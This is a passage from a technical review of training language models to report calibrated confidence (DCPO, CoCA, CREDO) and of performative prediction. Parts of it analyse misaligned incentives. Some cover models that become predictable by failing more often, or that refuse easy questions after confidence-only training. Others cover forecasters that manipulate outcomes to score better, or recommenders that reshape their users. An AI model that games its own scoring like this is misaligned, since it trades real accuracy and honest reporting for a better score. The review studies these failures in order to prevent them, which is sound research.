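| 1.5 billion, programming | 57.2% | 39.0% | 46.7% |
| 1.5 billion, factual | 19.8% | 16.8% | 18.9% |
| 3 billion, mathematics | 46.5% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| 3 billion, programming | 69.0% | 34.6% | 67.4% |
| 3 billion, factual | 26.0% | 23.9% | 24.7% |
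| 7 billion, mathematics | 50.2% | 51.5% | 47.9% |
| 7 billion, programming | 76.6% | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| 7 billion, factual | 31.4% | 30.7% | 28.9% |

Even with masking, CoCA was less accurate than plain correctness training in eight of the nine rows and tied in the other. For the two smaller models, having to state a confidence could explain the loss, since CoCA did better than correctness-only training that used the same format. The format cannot fully explain the results for the largest model, where CoCA was less accurate than both kinds of correctness-only training on mathematics and factual questions. The mathematics gap depends on a few AIME problems, but on TriviaQA the largest model scored 53.9% with CoCA and 59.1% with plain correctness training.

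### A gradient conflict with a missing term

Ma and colleagues justify DCPO with a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict in an overconfident model. Their Proposition 4.2 attaches a fixed confidence to each possible response. Let A be the model's accuracy on a question and C its average confidence, both averaged over its responses. The calibration loss ℓ(C, A) depends on both, so its gradient is

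∇ℓ = (∂ℓ/∂C) ∇C + (∂ℓ/∂A) ∇A

The proof in the main text keeps only the first term. Appendix A.2 writes A as a function of the model's weights, but it too drops the second term. The result is therefore correct only if training holds the target fixed, as a stop-gradient would.

The missing term can reverse the conclusion. Let d be the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Ma and colleagues use an inner product that measures changes in the probabilities of responses. With both terms included, the inner product between the direction that improves accuracy and the direction that improves calibration is

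−A(1 − A) × (d × ∂ℓ/∂C + ∂ℓ/∂A)

(Like the original result, this assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response independently.) If the loss is the squared gap (C − A)², this becomes

2A(1 − A)(C − A)(1 − d)

For an overconfident model, C is greater than A, and d cannot exceed 1. The inner product is therefore positive, and the two goals agree, whenever d is below 1 and the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

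For example, suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with confidence 0.95 in its right responses and 0.85 in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.89, which is 0.49 above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 50%, average confidence rises only to 0.90, and the gap shrinks to 0.40. The original proof includes the small rise in confidence but omits the larger rise in accuracy.

The sign also depends on the loss. The expected Brier score adds A(1 − A) to the squared gap, and its full inner product is

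A(1 − A) × (2C − 1 − 2d(C − A))

This is still positive in the example. But it is negative for any overconfident model whose average confidence is below one half and whose confidence is higher on right responses than on wrong ones. Such a model can improve its Brier score by failing more often, which is the incentive to become predictable.

Even with a fixed target, the proposition does not describe RLCR well. The proposition compares average confidence with average accuracy, so training can reduce overconfidence by making confident responses rarer. RLCR instead scores each response's confidence against that response's correctness. In the example, the confidence penalty is 0.0025 for a right response and about 0.72 for a wrong one, so the calibration score favours right responses. The losses that Ma and colleagues measured with RLCR therefore need another explanation.

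### What Theorem 5.1 assumes

In Theorem 5.1, Ma and colleagues state that, with decoupled training, the average confidence on each question equals the model's chance of answering it correctly. They conclude that DCPO gives consistent confidence estimates without interfering with the policy. But their proof assumes that training optimises confidence independently of reasoning, which would hold for two separate networks. DCPO uses a single network, so the theorem does not rule out leakage.

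Confidence can also be miscalibrated when its average on each question is right, as Fan and colleagues point out. Suppose a model solves a question 70% of the time and can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With h = 0.5 and a large group, the target confidence is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average is 0.7, as the theorem requires, but the answers with confidence 0.85 are all right and those with confidence 0.35 are all wrong.

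The theorem also requires a proper scoring rule, and DCPO's confidence reward uses an absolute difference, which is not proper. If the model solves a question 70% of the time and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it should report 0.7 each time. However, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, while reporting 0.85 gives only 0.15. The absolute penalty encourages overconfidence here because it is minimized by reporting the median target instead of the mean. For a question that the model solves 30% of the time, the report with the lowest expected penalty is 0.15, which is underconfident. CoCA's squared penalty avoids this problem.

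### Ablations of the separate rewards

In Ma and colleagues' own experiments, DCPO roughly matched the accuracy of correctness training, and its average ECE on mathematics was slightly better than RLCR's (0.128 vs. 0.139).

Removing the decoupling from DCPO lowered accuracy on mathematics from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258. This is the most direct evidence that separating the rewards helped. But RLCR also uses one reward for the whole response, and its ECE was about half that of DCPO without decoupling. Sharing a reward therefore does not by itself lead to such poor calibration, and the form of the combined reward must matter too.

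Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CoCA and got a different result. "Joint" means that every token was trained on the sum of the two rewards.

| Questions | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | ECE, separate | ECE, joint | AUROC, separate | AUROC, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.90% | 52.75% | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Programming | 77.49% | 77.41% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
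| Factual | 28.95% | 29.20% | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Accuracy was almost the same, apart from a gap on mathematics that came from a few AIME25 problems. The clearest difference was in confidence on programming questions, where the confidence scores of the model trained with the joint reward were barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

In CoCA, separate rewards mostly protected the confidence from the answer's reward. Suppose the model solves a question half the time and writes either "0.5" or "0.7" as its confidence. The confidence rewards are 0 and −0.04 respectively, while the answer's reward varies between 0 and 1. If training adds the two rewards together, whether it reinforces "0.5" depends mostly on whether the answer that follows is right. If the confidence tokens have their own advantage, training reinforces "0.5" consistently.

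### Two reruns of DCPO

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three random seeds for each method. The table shows averages on questions of the same kind as the training questions.

| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Programming, accuracy | Programming, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |

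This confirms that DCPO can preserve accuracy better than RLCR. But DCPO was worse calibrated than RLCR in both domains, and on mathematics it was no better calibrated than training for correctness alone. The mixed target and the absolute penalty might explain this, but Fan and colleagues tested neither in DCPO.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, found a larger loss of accuracy. They trained the same model for correctness alone and used its responses and hidden states to train a small separate network, which estimates confidence without changing the model. After 120 steps, DCPO's average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 5.0 points below this model's, and RLCR's was 9.9 points below. The separate network also had the best ECE, 0.096, compared with 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO.

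Ni and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to interference in the shared weights, but the format of the responses probably explains part of it. The model they trained only for correctness did not have to state a confidence. When they asked it for one, its accuracy fell from 47.3% to 43.0% on AIME24, from 34.7% to 33.0% on AIME25 and from 86.0% to 85.2% on MATH-500. A fairer measure of interference would compare DCPO with a model that also states a confidence during training but whose reward does not depend on the number it gives.

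### Refusing easy questions

Li and colleagues trained their model for one epoch on the accuracy reward alone, then for another on the confidence reward alone. Without the accuracy reward, the model began to refuse easy questions, such as the one about parallel vectors.

The model also refused to evaluate (sin α + cos α) / (sin α − 3 cos α) given tan α = 2. The answer is −3, because dividing the top and bottom by cos α gives 3 / (−1). The model stated a confidence of 0.005 and replied that it could not give a numerical answer because the instruction was unclear.

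The paper does not state whether the second stage masked the answer tokens. If it did not, the confidence reward may have reinforced the refusals. This effect would be indirect, because the target is the success rate of the whole group. One more right answer raises this rate, which lowers the confidence reward for the responses that stated the lowest confidence and raises it for those that stated the highest. Training would make failure more likely after a low stated confidence. In that case, the experiment shows the danger of rewarding answers for their confidence scores but doesn't test masking.

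If the second stage did mask the answer tokens, the refusals must have come through the shared weights or the confidence number. The model might first learn to write low numbers on hard questions, because they are accurate there, and then refuse more often after writing them. If it started doing the same on easy questions, its success rate on those would fall too, making the low numbers accurate there as well. Masking would then not be enough to protect the answers when confidence comes first.

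Other experiments make the first possibility somewhat more likely. In *Rewarding Doubt*, and in a similar run by Damani and colleagues, accuracy stayed roughly the same when confidence training gave the answer tokens no credit. But in both, the confidence came after the answer, so low confidence could not lead the model to refuse. Pavlenko and colleagues saw refusals with very low confidence when they added a logarithmic score to the correctness reward and applied the sum to the whole response. When they applied the logarithmic score only to the analysis and confidence tokens, the model reached 76.7% on MATH-500.

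Li and colleagues present CoCA as a solution because it trains both goals at once and uses masking to give each reward only to its own tokens. Their joint-reward run trained both goals at once without masking, and accuracy did not collapse, so keeping the accuracy reward was enough to prevent the refusals in this setting. Running the second stage again with and without masking would show whether masking alone can also prevent them.

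### How models compute a stated confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a model's stated confidence relies on internal signals that are partly separate from those that choose its answer. If the signals were the same, it would be difficult to train either the confidence or the answers without changing the other. The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, which gave short answers to trivia questions and then stated its confidence without writing out reasoning.

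They changed the model's hidden states at particular tokens and measured the effect on its stated confidence. The line break just after the answer was the most informative position. Replacing the hidden state there with one from a question on which the model was less confident lowered its stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Using one from a question on which it was more confident had the opposite effect. The same changes at the next token had no such effect.

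Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the model's attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Blocking the last token before the stated confidence from accessing the question and answer had little effect. Blocking its access to the line break changed the first token of the confidence in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control position. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it, stores the result and retrieves it when stating its confidence.

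This evaluation contains information beyond the answer's token probabilities. Several measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. When Kumaran and colleagues changed the hidden state at the token just before the answer, which directly produces the answer's first token, the stated confidence did not measurably change.

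These results suggest that DCPO may be able to improve confidence without changing the answers. But they concern separate positions in the text, and a language model applies the same weights at every position, so an update that changes the evaluation at the line break can still change how the model writes the answer. The experiments did not measure the inner product between the two gradients, so they do not show how much leakage to expect. They are also of little relevance to CoCA, because a model that states its confidence first has no answer to evaluate yet.

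## Confidence read from the probabilities of two reserved tokens: CREDO

In DCPO and CoCA, the model writes its confidence as a number, and only a reward can train it. CREDO (short for "confidence readout"), a method by Fan and colleagues, instead calculates confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens. Ordinary gradient descent can then train the confidence while reinforcement learning trains the answer.

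### Where confidence tokens come from

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, wanted a small language model to pass hard questions to a larger one. They had the small model answer training questions, then added a "confident" token after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. They fine-tuned the model on these examples with LoRA adapters. The confidence in a new answer is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a model with 8 billion parameters had to send 39% of the questions on to match the accuracy of one with 70 billion, compared with 90% when using the best alternative confidence score.

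Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples would also teach the model to repeat its wrong answers and mark them "unconfident", which would make errors more common and easier to predict. Chuang and colleagues prevent this by masking the wrong answers so that their tokens contribute no gradient. On the science questions of OpenBookQA, routing was more accurate with the mask than without it.

The mask does not fully separate the confidence from the predictor. Right answers stay in the loss, so fine-tuning changes how the model answers, as intended. The loss on the "unconfident" tokens also trains the adapter weights that the model uses to answer.

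### The readout

A CREDO response consists of an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence slot. Fan and colleagues add two tokens to the model's vocabulary, H for high confidence and L for low. At the first position in the slot, the confidence is

c = π(H) / (π(H) + π(L)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_H − z_L)))

where π is the probability of each token and z is its logit. If H has a probability of 0.6, L has 0.2 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.2, the confidence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The model then writes one of the tokens, but which one it writes does not affect c.

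The readout has the same form as a linear probe on the final hidden state, but CREDO trains the whole model along with it.

The calibration loss is (c − t)². As in DCPO's main experiments, the target t is the average of the response's own correctness and its group's success rate. If the response above is wrong and half the responses in its group are right, t is 0.25 and the loss is 0.25. The derivative with respect to z_H − z_L is 2(c − t) × c(1 − c), or about 0.19, so a training step narrows the gap between the logits and lowers the confidence.

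This target pulls the confidence towards the average for the question. Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being right, on a question that the model solves 60% of the time. With groups of eight, the readout that best fits the target is 0.77. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but keep the target because it is less noisy. Using correctness alone as the target lowered ECE on programming from 0.052 to 0.034, but raised it on mathematics from 0.094 to 0.101 and lowered accuracy on both.

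### The case against written numbers

Fan and colleagues' first objection to written numbers is that sampling them adds variance to the squared error. If q is the written number, then

expected (q − t)² = (average q − t)² + variance of q

If the target is 0.7, a model that writes "0.6" half the time and "0.8" half the time is right on average, but its expected squared error is 0.01. It can avoid this error only by always writing the same number after the same text.

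This disadvantage is small. Fan and colleagues recalculated the confidence of their baselines as an average over the digits each model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this lowered DCPO's Brier score only from 0.198 to 0.191 and left RLCR's at 0.171, while CREDO's was 0.086. Averaging helped more with ranking, raising the AUROC of the model trained for correctness alone from 0.775 to 0.864.

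The second objection is that a sampled number passes no gradient. The reward for writing "0.9" does not show that "0.6" would have scored better, so the model has to try both. A loss on c gives the direction and size of the correction every time. But developers can also train number tokens this way. *ConfTuner* (2025) calculates a Brier score from the probabilities of a fixed set of written confidence tokens and trains on it. When Fan and colleagues applied their own regression to averaged digits instead of H and L, AUROC on mathematics was 0.671, compared with 0.933 for CREDO, so a direct gradient does not fully explain CREDO's results.

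The third objection is that written confidence is concentrated on a few values. On programming problems, DCPO's confidence took about 10 distinct values and RLCR's about 12, while CREDO's took 932. DCPO gave half of all answers its highest value, so no threshold could separate the better answers in that half from the worse ones. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up at least 78% of its reports.

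Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace the collapse to the model's habits before reinforcement learning. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Training rarely samples low values, so it has little chance to reinforce them. The gradient for the logit of a value is

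probability of the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes its confidence as either "0.9" or "0.3". Under the Brier score, the gradient towards "0.3" is about 13 times stronger if the model writes "0.3" half the time than if it writes it 2% of the time.

Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on responses chosen so that all confidence values are equally common. When an answer is wrong, they train only on the confidence that follows it, as Chuang and colleagues do. The table shows averages over eight mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B, which Fan and colleagues also used.

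| Method | ECE | ECE with fine-tuning first | AUROC | AUROC with fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.086 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.807 | 0.856 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.782 | 0.851 |

Accuracy did not fall for any of the three. The fine-tuned models still wrote numbers but spread them more widely, so the collapse depends at least partly on where training starts. Neither paper compares this remedy with CREDO.

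### Accuracy and calibration

The table adds CREDO and the AUROC scores to Fan and colleagues' three-seed comparison of the other methods, on problems from the training domain.

| Method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Mathematics, AUROC | Programming, accuracy | Programming, ECE | Programming, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
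| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO had the best average in every column, although RLCR's ECE on programming was within the margin of error of CREDO's. Among the most confident half of each system's mathematics answers, 98.6% were right with CREDO and 95.8% with DCPO.

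CREDO's lead in accuracy disappeared on the domain the models had not trained on. Models trained on mathematics got 50.4% of programming problems right with CREDO and 50.8% with DCPO. CREDO was still much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.138 compared with 0.228 for RLCR, the next best.

### Shared weights, separate credit

The model writes its response before it calculates c, and the regression loss treats both that text and the target as fixed, so the loss cannot reward the choice of an answer. Like DCPO's masking, this removes the model's direct incentive to become predictable.

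*Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) shows how differently the same score can act as a reward and as a loss. Yuan's model picks one of several options, and its confidence is the probability it gave to that option. If the right option has a probability of 0.7 and two wrong ones have 0.2 and 0.1, a reward of 1 minus the Brier score gives 0.91 for picking the right option, but 0.96 and 0.99 for picking the wrong ones. The least likely wrong option therefore gets the largest reward. In one run, this reward cut accuracy on questions with ordered answers from 63.6% to 11.1%. Using the score directly as a loss avoided the collapse, because the loss lowers the probability of a wrong option and raises that of the right one.

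CREDO rewards the analysis for accurate confidence. The reward is 1 − (c − t)², and masking applies it only to the analysis tokens, which come after the answer.

Fan and colleagues write that the policy gradient and the calibration loss "share parameters but no credit". The calibration loss still updates those shared parameters, so it can change the answers, as in DCPO.

### Extra weight for surprising results

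CREDO also lets the confidence influence the answers on purpose. In *discrepancy weighting*, each response gets a weight based on the gap between its outcome and its confidence:

gap = |correctness − c|

weight = 1 + κ × (gap − average gap in the group)

CREDO multiplies the answer's advantage by this weight. Fan and colleagues set κ to 0.25 for mathematics and 0.5 for programming. They also limit the weight to between 0.5 and 2, but it never leaves that range at these settings. The table uses κ = 0.5 and the same four responses as the earlier examples.

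| Response | Gap | Weight | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, confidence 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| right, confidence 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| wrong, confidence 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −1 | −0.8 |
| wrong, confidence 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 |

Unexpected successes and confident mistakes count for more. RLCR does the opposite with right answers, reinforcing the confident one more.

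The weights are always positive, so they cannot turn a penalty into a reward. If all the responses follow the required format, every right answer becomes more likely and every wrong one less likely. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for replacing a doubtful answer with one that is surely wrong.

The weighting can still affect which errors remain. It discourages confident errors more than doubtful ones, so a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones the model already doubts, which are easier to forecast. It has the opposite effect on right answers, because it favours those the model did not expect. The weighting therefore puts some pressure on the model to make its errors predictable, but the model can do so without giving up right answers.

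Two related methods use confidence to adjust how strongly training reinforces answers. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) argues for larger penalties on wrong responses that training has made more likely. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mixes the model's own score for an answer into the advantage, with a weight of 0.1. This changes a wrong answer's advantage from −1 to −0.8 if the model's score for it is one standard deviation above the group's average. LaSeR therefore reduces the penalty for a confident mistake, whereas CREDO would increase it.

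In Fan and colleagues' tests, each a single run, weighting improved accuracy at every strength they tried:

| κ | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, AUROC | Programming, accuracy | Programming, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1% | 0.904 | 57.2% | 0.843 |
| 0.25 | 75.3% | 0.933 | 58.4% | 0.854 |
| 0.5 | 74.9% | 0.924 | 61.4% | 0.869 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.924 | 59.1% | 0.858 |

AUROC also rose, as it would if the remaining errors were easier to predict, but accuracy did not fall. Weights based on written confidence raised RLCR's accuracy on mathematics from 68.2% to 70.1% but barely changed DCPO's. Fan and colleagues suggest that written confidence varies too little within a group for the weights to have much effect.

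### What a stop-gradient would change

With a stop-gradient between the final hidden state and the readout, the calibration loss would train only the output weights of H and L. The readout would then be a linear probe trained alongside the policy, always on fresh labels. The regression could no longer disturb the answers, but it also could not shape the features it uses. The analysis reward and the discrepancy weights would still affect the model.

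No published ablation makes only this change. The closest is a model trained only for correctness, with a separate head that learns to predict whether each response is right. The table compares it with other single runs.

| Version | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, ECE | Programming, accuracy | Programming, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 61.4% | 0.052 |
| CREDO without weighting | 72.1% | 0.122 | 57.2% | 0.051 |
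| CREDO without regression | 69.6% | 0.241 | 61.1% | 0.172 |
| Correctness only, separate head | 70.2% | 0.106 | 59.9% | 0.125 |

On mathematics, the separate head was almost as well calibrated as CREDO, so good calibration there did not require training the whole model on the confidence loss. On programming, the separate head's ECE was more than twice CREDO's. That gap may not come from keeping the confidence loss's gradient out of the rest of the model, because the separate head also had a different loss and target, and its model had no discrepancy weighting.

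The clearest evidence on leakage comes from training CREDO without weighting. Accuracy was 72.1% on mathematics, compared with 71.7% for correctness-only training with the same random seed, and 57.2% on programming, compared with a three-seed average of 58.1%. The regression and the analysis reward together therefore did little harm to accuracy, and most of CREDO's lead seems to come from the weighting. Removing the regression did not improve accuracy either, but that run is harder to interpret because the weights then relied on a poorly calibrated readout.

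LaSeR provides similar evidence. It trains the log-probability of one reserved token to indicate whether the solution is correct, also through shared weights. One version kept this score out of the answer's advantage, and its average accuracy on mathematics differed from that of ordinary GRPO by +1.6, −0.7 and +0.4 points for three models. Yang and colleagues designed the loss to keep the token's probability tiny, and warn that pushing it towards 1 could cause "strong interference" with reasoning.

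If leakage were a serious problem in CREDO, accuracy should fall as the weight on the calibration loss rises. Fan and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, and accuracy on mathematics was 71.5%, 75.3%, 70.8% and 71.6%, which is not a steady decline. However, accuracy at the chosen weight, 0.03, was about four points higher than at the next weight on either side. If the researchers chose it using these test results, part of CREDO's lead may be luck.

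A direct test would train CREDO with and without the stop-gradient, using several seeds. It would leave out discrepancy weighting so that confidence could not affect the answers through those weights. Any consistent difference in accuracy would measure how much the regression gradient affects the answers, and the difference in AUROC would show how much the confidence readout improves when its gradient can shape the features it reads.

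## When confidence scores feed back into training or into the world

Freezing a predictor, detaching its features or masking its answer tokens removes one way a confidence score can change the predictions, but others remain. A published forecast can change the event it describes, and developers can use confidence scores to decide which model to keep, which examples to train on or which answers to reward. Any of these can favour predictable outcomes, even if the predictor receives no gradient from a confidence loss.

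### A forecast that changes the event

A newspaper that predicts a bank run may cause one. Let p be the announced probability of an event, and f(p) the probability that the event happens after the announcement. The expected Brier score again has two parts:

(f(p) − p)² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The first is the inaccuracy of the forecast and the second is the unpredictability of the event. Here the announcement affects both.

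Suppose that announcing p makes the event happen with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. The expected Brier score is then 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p².

| Announced p | Probability of the event | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
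| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast, 0.5, has the worst expected score. Announcing 0 or 1 is wrong by 0.2, but it makes the event predictable enough that the expected score is still better.

A forecast p is a fixed point if it equals the probability f(p) that it brings about. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that if f varies smoothly and has no special relationship to the scoring rule, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point between 0 and 1.

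The forecaster's influence does not have to be strong for the best-scoring forecast to be inaccurate. If announcing probability p makes the event happen with probability 0.6 + 0.25p, the fixed point, where the forecast matches the true probability, is 0.8. But the best expected score comes from announcing 0.95, when the true probability is about 0.84. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

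Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the true probability as desired. But these rules reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on them might forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule achieves this closeness in general.

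### A stop-gradient on the outcome

Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, keep the scoring rule and change what training can optimise. They put a stop-gradient on f(p), so that each training step adjusts the forecast as if the probability of the event were fixed. In the first example, the gradient of the expected Brier score is

−0.4 × (p − 0.5) without the stop-gradient

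0.8 × (p − 0.5) with the stop-gradient

Gradient descent raises a forecast of 0.6 towards 1 without the stop-gradient, and lowers it towards 0.5 with the stop-gradient. If each step sets the forecast to the current probability of the event, a forecaster that starts at 0.9 announces 0.74, then 0.64, then 0.59, and approaches 0.5.

Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the scoring rule is strictly proper, a forecast is optimal under this objective exactly when it is a fixed point. If the slope of f at a fixed point is less than 1, training that starts near that point and takes small enough steps converges to it. In the example, the slope is 0.6.

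Ordinary training on observed events already includes this stop-gradient. The forecaster announces p, the event does or does not happen, and training differentiates the squared error with the outcome held fixed. Averaged over many events, the gradient is 2(p − f(p)), as in the example.

Reinforcement learning brings the incentive back. If the score is a reward, the model tries different announcements and training reinforces those that score well. The average penalty is 0.20 for announcing 1 and 0.25 for announcing 0.5, so training favours 1. This doesn't require a gradient to pass through the event. Yuan's model showed a similar contrast between using a Brier score as a loss and using it as a reward.

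### Several fixed points, or none

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run after a newspaper's AI announces p is

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The function f has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Its slope is 0.4 at 0.1, about 1.2 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9, so training with a stop-gradient can settle at 0.1 or 0.9 but moves away from 0.6. A forecaster that starts at 0.55 ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.65 ends at 0.9. Both final forecasts are accurate, but the run is nine times as likely in the second case. Without the stop-gradient, the forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing a run with certainty, and the run then happens with probability 0.946.

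A stop-gradient therefore makes the forecast honest, but it doesn't ensure a good outcome. Treutlein and Hudson also warn that a capable forecaster with a stop-gradient may still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point, a forecast that makes itself true, possibly with bad consequences. This could happen even though its objective doesn't favour one fixed point over another. They still prefer such a forecaster to one without a stop-gradient, because it reports its actual estimate and does not choose the fixed point that scores best. But they consider it safest to forecast only things that the forecaster cannot influence. They add that, on new questions, a trained model may optimise a different objective from the one it was trained on.

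If f is discontinuous, it may have no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid-19 forecast. If the announced probability of many cases is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. Every forecast of a single probability is therefore wrong. A pair of forecasts, one for the case with distancing and one for the case without, can be correct, because the announcement affects the number of cases only through the government's decision.

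Conditional forecasts do not fully remove the incentive, however. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to reward correct conditional forecasts. Suppose a hospital will choose whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast chance of success, and treatment A works 10% of the time and treatment B 60%. An honest forecaster leads the hospital to choose B and has an expected Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A forecaster that reports an honest 0.1 for A but 0.05 for B leads the hospital to choose A and has an expected score of 0.09. Nobody checks the false forecast for B, because the hospital doesn't use B. The dishonest forecaster gets the better score because the worse treatment's result is easier to predict.

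Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events. This is consistent with the Covid-19 example because Perdomo uses a different standard of accuracy, outcome indistinguishability. Predictions meet this standard if certain tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the forecasts. Perdomo also shows that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

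### Selection outside the gradient

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied systems that can improve their performance by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news site that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the training algorithm does not respond to it, and tested whether a second layer of training could reveal it.

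In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting 0 for both gives the lowest expected squared error on the current step. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the error on the first number later. Gradient descent treats each pair of numbers as unaffected by the model's predictions, so the gradient doesn't reflect the later benefit.

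The second layer was population-based training, which trains many models in parallel and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. A model that happens to predict above 0.5 can have lower error later, and this outer loop then copies its weights. Models almost never exploited the hidden incentive under gradient descent alone, but they often did under population-based training with a large population, although the loss was the same.

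In the second test, a model plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the model only on its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training again led many models to cooperate, even when the outer loop selected after every step.

This last result is surprising because an outer loop that looks only one step ahead does not take later rewards into account. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop favors cooperation because a model that cooperates now probably cooperated at the previous step too, and so is probably receiving the benefit when the loop selects models. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, can pick up the same correlation without an outer loop. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10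 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen to make this possible. Measuring performance over a shorter period therefore does not reliably hide the incentive.

They also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing a reader an article increased interest in similar ones. Readers' loyalty rose or fell depending on how much the top article interested them. In each of 20 trials, they trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with or without an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. The outer loop raised accuracy faster, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Often only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps.

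More accurate recommenders might change their readers more even without the outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two groups at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, the recommenders with the outer loop changed readers more, and below that they changed them less. The simulation guaranteed that readers would change, so it is weak evidence of how much real sites change theirs. But it shows that selecting recommenders for accuracy alone can increase how much they change readers.

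The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the models between copies of the environment, so if a model sacrifices current performance, a competitor gets the later benefit. With swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop, except in some small populations. Swapping did not help on the simulated news site, perhaps because the copies had diverged and needed different recommendations.

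### Choosing checkpoints by calibration

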